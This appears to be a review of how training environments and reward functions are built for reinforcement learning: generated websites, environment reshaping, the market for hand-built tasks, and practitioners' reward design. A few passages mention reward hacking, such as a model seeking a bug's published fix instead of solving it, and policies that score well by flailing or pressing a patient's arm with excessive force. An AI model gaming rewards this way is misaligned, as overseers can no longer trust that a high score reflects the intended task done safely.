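Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, measured how often generated websites fail. A language model created 500 sites, including shops, banks and health services, with 6,842 tasks. An automatic search found a way to complete only 48.6% of the tasks. The others had faults such as a missing button or a link to a page that did not exist.

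Zhang and colleagues built a repair system that combines fixed rules with four GPT-4 checkers, each for a different kind of fault. After three rounds of repair, 90.7% of tasks were feasible. The full process reached 94.8% and took 18 minutes per website. Fixed rules alone reached 53.2%, and a single GPT-4 checker reached 70.4%. Human testers completed 36.9% of tasks on the original sites and 91.4% on the repaired ones, which supports the automatic measurements.

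To see whether repairs improved training, Zhang and colleagues trained a small non-language model with fewer than 10 million parameters and tested it on three existing benchmarks of web tasks.

| Training condition | WebArena (selected tasks) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired websites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired, reward for success only | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired, with extra reward for progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

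When only success was rewarded, the repaired sites gave clearly better results on WebShop and MiniWoB++, but the 2.3-point gain on WebArena could be due to chance. The gains may also differ for language models, whose training already covers how websites usually work.

The agent receives an extra reward for progress, equal to half the change in the weighted share of task conditions it has met. This resembles potential-based shaping, but the formula has no discount factor, and the agent keeps its reward for partial progress when the episode ends. Potential-based shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same therefore does not apply.

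When Zhang and colleagues put faults back into repaired websites, missing buttons and inaccessible forms reduced the agent's success most. Content faults, such as placeholder text or an invalid price, were more common but often did little harm. A count of faults is therefore a poor measure of whether a website is good enough for training.

### Reshaping environments that people built

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) wraps an environment that people have already built and changes what the agent encounters. The original verifier still checks whether the agent succeeded, so the method needs no generated verifier. In a text-based household simulation, for example, the agent has to put a clean mug on a desk. The wrapper can hide the mug in a drawer, shorten the room descriptions or add a second task.

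A language model reads records of the agent's attempts, identifies a weakness and writes a change that targets it. The software then runs the agent again, and the model accepts the change only if the task is still solvable and the new attempts suggest that the change will teach the missing skill. Otherwise, the model revises or rejects it.

Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning in either the original or the reshaped environments. In the household simulation, reshaping raised the success rate from 81.4% to 87.9% on familiar kinds of task but lowered it from 89.6% to 88.8% on unfamiliar ones. On WebShop, the success rate rose from 66.0% to 67.4%.

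They compared reshaped environments with generated ones only in a different setting, where the model's weights stay fixed and the model consults written advice drawn from earlier attempts. They tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that people had checked.

| Source of advice (300 environments each) | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No advice | 47.7% |
| Generated environments | 50.4% |
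| Original environments | 52.1% |
| Reshaped environments | 54.8% |

Only the reshaped environments targeted the agent's current weaknesses, so their lead may have come from the targeting rather than the human-built verifiers. EnvHarness needs an existing environment to wrap, and it keeps any faults in that environment's verifier.

### What AI developers report

Researchers at several large AI developers have worked on generated or reshaped environments. Amazon researchers created AutoGym, and Google researchers contributed to EnvHarness. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance's Seed group, describes one of the larger collections, with 1,978 environments and 19,822 software tools. A language-model agent gathered the data for these environments from the web, and a second agent wrote the tools and their tests.

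Some tasks in *Agent-World* begin with a plausible sequence of tool calls. Software runs the sequence and records the result. A language model then writes a question that the result answers, so, as in AutoGym, a solution exists before the final question does. But the filter for tools was lenient, because a tool only had to pass more than half of its own tests.

These projects trained models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They show that developers are interested in generated tasks, but they do not show what share of the tasks used to train the developers' main models is generated.

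A large collection of environments does not guarantee useful training. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that methods for checking correctness are well established, but finds much less research on measuring the variety, complexity and realism of environments.

### The market for hand-built environments

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. The sample is small, and some interviewees have a commercial interest in demand for environments, but the market is mostly private and few such accounts are available.

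Developers buy environments from specialist start-ups and from companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data. They also build their own, which keeps their training priorities secret and avoids a supplier's profit margin. One founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". Demand began with mathematics and coding, but Barber and Denain report significant growth in office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One founder expected this area to "explode".

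| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At typical prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The report does not show how much Anthropic actually spent.

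Interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good environment. A model asked to fix a bug might search for the published solution or look at later versions of the code that contain it. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to find such loopholes.

Buyers also want tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks the model cannot yet do, because they may become learnable later, and dropping tasks once the model succeeds at them about 70% of the time.

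Interviewees said the main obstacle to growth is quality control. Experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. One researcher worried about contractors "just using LLMs", so some tasks sold as human work may be partly generated. Another complained that many copies of websites are buggy and useless because their makers let a language model write the code with little checking. These complaints are consistent with the high share of impossible tasks that Zhang and colleagues found.

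### Whether cheap tasks waste computation

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that developers should pay much more for each task. The three work at Mechanize, which sells environments, and their article ends with an advertisement for engineers to build them. They therefore have a financial interest in the conclusion, but readers can check the argument.

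They estimate how much a developer spends on computation for one task. Suppose each attempt produces 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model makes 64 attempts, and a million tokens cost $15. One training run then costs

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

per task. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues argue that spending only $100 on a task would then make little sense, because a poor task wastes the computation. They compare it to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari.

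Each number in the calculation is uncertain. The $15 is the price customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, so it represents revenue the developer could have earned by selling the computation. A developer with spare capacity gives up less. Erdil and colleagues had seen attempts averaging only about 100,000 tokens, and reached 500,000 by assuming another year of fivefold growth. The calculation assumes 64 attempts per task, but Lv and colleagues used eight, although some of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned 64 or 128.

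A fairer comparison measures how much the model learns per dollar spent on the task and computing combined. The table compares hand-built tasks with a generated task that costs $4. It shows how many times as much the model must learn from a hand-built task to justify its price.

| Assumptions | Computing cost over five runs | Hand-built task at $200 | Hand-built task at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
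| 500,000 tokens, 64 attempts | $2,400 | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 100,000 tokens, 64 attempts | $480 | 1.4 times | 5.1 times |
| 500,000 tokens, 8 attempts | $300 | 1.6 times | 7.6 times |

Under Mechanize's own assumptions, even a $2,000 task is worth buying if a model learns about twice as much from it as from a generated one. If the model makes shorter or fewer attempts, the $2,000 task has to be far better to justify its price. A $200 task is easier to justify in every case.

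There is little evidence on how much more agents learn from hand-built tasks than from generated ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with written advice, the original environments raised success by 4.5 points and the generated ones by 2.7, a ratio of about 1.7. At that ratio, paying $200 would be worthwhile in the first two cases and roughly break even in the third, but paying $2,000 would not be worthwhile in any of them. The ratio is a very rough guide because the model's weights did not change and the original environments came from the same benchmark as the test.

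The counterargument is that a good task need not be expensive. Automatic repair nearly doubled the share of feasible tasks on Zhang and colleagues' websites, and a generator can keep producing new tasks as the agent improves. A developer can also try a task a few times and drop it before spending $2,400 on it.

Testing generated tasks also costs money. At Mechanize's prices, eight attempts at one task cost $60. If only one generated task in eight is usable, as in SCALECUA, and the developer tests all eight this way, finding the usable one costs $480 in computation. That is more than the cheapest hand-built tasks cost, although running the reference solution first could remove many faulty tasks at little cost. Generated tasks are therefore cheapest when attempts are short or most of the tasks are usable.

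Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that developers would favour quality over quantity within about a year, and would probably soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain reported were lower. But they gave spending in 2026 as a projection, so their article probably came too early to show whether the prediction was right.

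## Why practitioners usually choose simpler methods

Outside language models, few teams use learned methods to set rewards or choose tasks. Surveys have recorded what practitioners do but not why, so any explanation must be inferred from costs, experiments and the methods teams chose instead.

### Trial and error in practice

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two US universities who had all designed a reward in the previous year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Fifteen had started from a reward that someone else had written, and 18 judged their rewards by watching the trained agent. Seven had found the agent exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

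In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training software to drive and wrote to some of the research teams. The eight teams that explained how they had arrived at their reward had all written a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the terms or weights by hand until the agent drove well enough.

Many of the resulting rewards were seriously flawed because they scored a crash higher than staying parked. For example, if a reward gives 100 points for covering half the route and deducts 50 for a crash, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 and a parked car scores 0. Seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test had this flaw, although one of the nine came from a racing game, where a crash does no real damage. A designer can find the flaw with arithmetic alone, without training an agent.

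These samples are small, the two studies share several authors, and both came out before *Eureka* made language-model reward search well known. A newer study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), had only 11 participants, who chose between existing rewards, so it doesn't show how practitioners normally work. Counting published papers wouldn't show this either, because the counts can miss the simplest rewards. For example, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) left out papers that used a plain success signal without analysing it.

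Recent robotics papers suggest that little has changed, though two examples cannot show how common a practice is. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) trains a walking humanoid on a weighted sum of 19 terms, including penalties for sliding feet and jerky joints. The walking reward in *Shape Your Body* (2026) has 23 terms. Two reward the robot for following a commanded speed and direction, two reward it for staying upright, and the other 19 are penalties.

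### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward function that works with one learning algorithm may fail with another, a problem that Booth and colleagues call *reward overfitting*. They measured it in a version of the hungry-thirsty gridworld, where the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. After dropping the reward functions that were obviously wrong, they trained ten Q-learning agents on each of the remaining 5,196 under several settings.

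They ranked the rewards by the total time agents stayed fed during training. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.12. At 0.12, two rankings put the same reward ahead in about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

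Some disagreement is natural, because a lower discount factor makes distant food worth less and can change which policy is best. But the learning rate does not affect which policy is best, and changing it still gave a correlation of only 0.11.

A smaller test compared 107 hand-written rewards under four algorithms, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, agents stayed fed for about 139,000 steps during training when they used the DDQN algorithm and about 15,000 when they used A2C.

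Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent in this world. They called the participants experts, but 29 were students, and passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Participants tried about four rewards on average. Almost all (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse one.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some placements of the food and water. Most participants had scored each state by how good it seemed, without adding up what the agent would collect over time. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The order looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking forever. An agent that stays by the water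 collects 0.3 at most steps, while one that leaves to eat risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

The study's 68% figure for overfitting is less certain. It covers the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Someone who tries four rewards discards three, and testing each with three algorithms gives nine chances to be counted as overfitting. The test also did not account for which algorithm the participant had chosen, so it shows that results depend on the algorithm, but not that participants had fitted their rewards to the one they used.

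These faults are a reason to automate reward design, but an automatic search can overfit too, because it picks whichever of many rewards works best with a single algorithm.

### What a search costs

Suppose a search tries 16 reward functions in each of five rounds and trains three agents per function to average out random variation. That takes 16 × 5 × 3 = 240 training runs. Eureka's search takes 80, because it trains only one agent per function. A person who tries four reward functions by hand, with three agents each, needs 12 runs.

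| Length of one run | Machine time for the search | Machine time for four manual attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 80 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 hour | 10 days | 12 hours |
| 1 week | 4.6 years | 12 weeks |

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) note in *Position* that some of the leading methods for moving policies from simulation to real robots take weeks to train a single policy. Automated reward search need not take much longer than tuning rewards by hand, since the search finishes in the time of five runs on 48 machines, while a person with three machines needs the time of four. For a well-funded team, the search therefore mainly requires more computing, not much more time.

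The computation required explains why teams avoid large searches better than it explains why they avoid methods that need little of it. Bahrpeyma's ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, put the extra computation at low for potentials learned from the agent's own value estimates, high for outer-loop methods, and very high for rewards written by language models. A fixed potential adds almost no computation, yet none of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy. Potentials are guaranteed to preserve the best policy only for a task reward that someone has written down, so these teams would have had to define good driving first.

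Hand-written rewards also take less work than they seem to, because teams reuse them. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) used one set of terms and weights for a large collection of computer-generated robots, changing only four weights to improve how the humanoids walked. *Shape Your Body* uses the same weights as that paper for at least four terms: following the commanded speed, following the commanded turn, not bouncing and not rocking. Once a reward has worked on many robots, a team with a similar robot has little reason to run an automatic search for a new one.

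Other tools help people choose a reward instead of replacing them. Muslimani and colleagues ask a person to compare pairs of behaviours, then calculate how well a reward agrees with those comparisons. Without ties, their score is

(agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

so a reward that agrees with nine comparisons out of ten scores 0.8. In their study, practitioners who saw this score were 41% more successful at picking rewards that trained good policies. The score takes some of the person's time but no training runs.

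### More settings to tune

Automating the reward still leaves settings to tune. Bahrpeyma lists those that adaptive methods add, including how fast the reward changes, how often it updates and the learning rate of the outer loop. Using a language model to search for a reward adds others, such as how many candidates to write, what feedback to give and which candidates to keep.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, tested how much these choices matter. It rebuilt 14 published methods in one program with more than 300 adjustable choices, then compared six of them on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Each search trained 40 policies, except for one method that used less computation. REvolve, an evolutionary method, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the other methods was consistently better than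 another, although several of their inventors had reported clear gains over Eureka.

The researchers then switched 30 individual choices on and off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training
- summarising the feedback given to the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

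A practitioner who adopted a complicated method would therefore have had little chance of knowing which parts were useful. Finding a good combination also took many training runs. The researchers tried 24 combinations on four tasks, mostly with 24 to 30 runs per search. Even with only one search for each combination on each task, that comes to about 2,300 runs.

But the resulting recipe also worked well on other tasks. It and a close variant ranked first and second overall, even when the researchers excluded the tasks used to develop them. If this holds more widely, one group could do the tuning for everyone. The study appeared in October 2026, too recently to have influenced practice much, and it covered only robot control with reward code written by one language model.

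### What the score leaves out

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also gives a reason practitioners may want to keep control of the reward. In tests where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's maximum score. Two of the researchers watched videos and judged all nine unnatural, with some robots flailing wildly. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

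Only two people rated the videos, and both had helped write the paper, but few viewers would disagree about these examples. Many of the penalties in hand-written walking rewards exist to prevent this sort of movement. A search that selects rewards by a score could also prevent it if the score measured force, sliding and jerky motion. But someone would have to write that score, as someone does for Eureka, and that would take much of the work of writing the reward itself.

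### What published comparisons leave open

A practitioner who reads that an adaptive reward raised success from 40% to 70% still doesn't know whether to use it. Bahrpeyma proposes that studies of adaptive shaping compare the new method with at least three baselines: no shaping, the best fixed potential, and the same method with its adaptation switched off. The following invented results show what each comparison adds.

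| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No shaping | 40% |
| Best fixed potential | 68% |
| Adaptive method with adaptation switched off | 69% |
| Adaptive method | 70% |

The score rises 30 points from the first row to the last, but a fixed potential provides almost all of that gain, and adaptation adds only one point. If the third row were 50% instead, adaptation would add 20 points. A study that reported only the first and last rows would look the same in either case, so a reader could conclude that shaping helped but not that adaptation was needed.

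Unequal tuning can make a method look better than an equally good baseline. Suppose the success rates of two equally good methods vary by chance from one setting to the next, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of 5 settings will score about 5.8 points above the mean, and the best of 50 about 11.2. If the inventors try 50 settings for their own method and 5 for the baseline, their method will appear about 5.4 points better. Bahrpeyma therefore asks for comparable tuning budgets.

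The proposed standard also includes a test with deliberately misleading guidance, which Hu et al. and Behboudian et al. have already run for their methods. Researchers should also report how they handled replay buffers and reward normalisation, which can break a theoretical guarantee, and how a task came to be sparse. Researchers often create sparse tasks by deleting the dense reward from an existing benchmark, but the benchmark's smooth structure remains and may make the task easier to solve with a learned potential than a naturally sparse one.

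Bahrpeyma did not check how many published studies meet the standard, so the review does not show that the evidence is generally weak. But in some cases, closer testing has removed an apparent advantage. Rutherford and colleagues, for example, found that popular ways of choosing levels did little better than random selection. A practitioner who knows of such cases has reason to wait for independent results.

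### The rest of the training setup

Even a perfect method for designing rewards would automate only part of the work. Park and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck in robotics is *environment shaping*, which covers the reward and everything else people adjust to make a task learnable. Practitioners must also choose what the policy observes, what its outputs control, where episodes start and when a failed attempt ends.

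Park and colleagues tested these choices on standard simulated robots by undoing them one at a time. For example, they gave the policy the simulator's raw data instead of hand-chosen observations, or sent its outputs straight to the motors instead of using hand-chosen actions. They then evaluated every policy in an environment with none of the human adjustments.

| Human choice removed | Humanoid's score | Robot hand's score |
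|---|---|---|
| None | 7,554 | 38,777 |
| Shaped reward | 5,237 | 0 |
| Observations | 0 | 2,114 |
| Actions | 67 | 21,530 |
| Early end to failed episodes | 705 | 0 |
| Varied starting positions | 5,735 | 0 |

The humanoid kept more than two-thirds of its score without the shaped reward but almost none without suitable observations or actions. The robot hand needed nearly all of the human design choices, but a four-legged robot did slightly better without early episode endings or varied starts.

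These choices also affect one another. When Park and colleagues improved one part of the setup at a time, they reached designs that they could improve further only by changing two or more parts at once. They also used Eureka, with GPT-4, to design parts of the setup for the four-legged robot. The human design scored 0.973. Eureka scored 0.986 when it designed only the reward, 0.967 when it designed only the observations and 0.982 when it designed only the actions. The score fell to 0.196 when it designed the reward and observations together, and to 0.536 when it designed the reward and actions. When asked for all three, GPT-4 failed to write working code.

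This was a single task with a 2024 language model, and current models write much better code. Researchers have also started to work on joint design. LIMEN, a 2026 method by Jaswal and colleagues, searches for observations and rewards together. But Park and colleagues suggested in a talk on their paper that graduate students still design the whole problem by trial and error. For a team that chooses the observations and actions by hand, automating the reward saves less than it seems to, because each change to the observations may require a different reward, and so another 240 runs.

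### Simple rules that adapt the task

Teams have adopted some automation, mostly in the form of short rules. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, all the penalties start at zero and rise steadily during training, so a robot can first learn to move and then learn to move well. This also makes the exact weights matter less. Knox and colleagues suggest the same for driving, where a full collision penalty might teach an untrained agent never to move. The penalty could instead start small and grow to its true value.

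Other rules respond to the agent's performance. Rudin and colleagues (2022) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once on patches of ground of increasing difficulty. A robot that crosses its patch starts the next episode on a harder one, and a robot that covers less than half the expected distance moves to an easier one. OpenAI's *automatic domain randomisation*, which helped to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube in 2019, similarly adjusts the range of each physical property in the simulator, such as the size of the cube. It tests the policy at the edge of the range, for example with the largest cube. The range widens if the policy does well there and narrows if it does badly.

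Both rules are automatic curricula. Like a goal generator, they keep tasks near the limit of what the agent can do, but they don't require training a second network. However, a person has to know in advance what makes the task harder. This is easy for the height of a step or the size of a cube, but less so for a maze or a mathematics problem. How rare automatic methods are therefore depends on whether such rules count as automatic.

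Fast simulation makes sparse rewards less of an obstacle. If a robot arm moving at random would succeed about once in 21 hours, 4,096 simulated copies running at the same time would produce a success about every 18 seconds of simulated time. Successes are still a tiny share of the data, so simulation alone does not solve the problem, but it gives the learner some successes to learn from. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes a very large training run in which one policy learned to cross every type of terrain with the same reward. Most of that reward came from success and failure, with five smaller terms for things like posture and effort.

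Demonstrations can replace some of the hand-written reward terms. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) reports that several teams have used *adversarial motion priors* instead of complicated rewards. A second network is trained to distinguish the robot's movements from a set of recorded ones, and the robot receives a higher reward when the network fails. This is itself a learned reward, and it appeals to practitioners because they can supply examples of good movement without describing it in a formula.

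Some roboticists expect large models trained on recorded robot data to make reinforcement learning less important. In their talk, Park and colleagues presented this as the main opposing view and replied that reinforcement learning can produce more robust behaviour than imitation and can also supply training data for such models. Tsao and colleagues have already combined the two approaches, starting from a robot model that succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. At a 10% success rate, eight attempts in a row will all fail 43% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a robot that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

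Language-model developers use the same arithmetic to choose problems. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, a group of eight answers will be all right or all wrong with probability p⁸ + (1−p)⁸, and the model learns nothing from such a group.

| Success rate (p) | Chance that all eight attempts get the same result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% or 20% | 17% |
| 95% or 5% | 66% |
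| 99% or 1% | 92% |

A common remedy is to drop the groups in which every answer got the same result. DAPO, a training method published in 2025 by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch of groups with mixed results. This is a crude way to choose tasks by learnability, and it needs no generator, no estimate of regret and hardly any new code.

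The filter does not recover the computation spent on the dropped answers. If the model attempts each problem eight times and solves every problem 95% of the time, it has to attempt about three problems for each one that remains. A team can avoid this computation by testing all the problems once before training and removing those where the attempts all succeed or all fail. But that test would also remove about two-thirds of the problems that the model solves 5% of the time, and some of those may be the ones it most needs to practise. The team would have to retest the rejected problems as the model improves.
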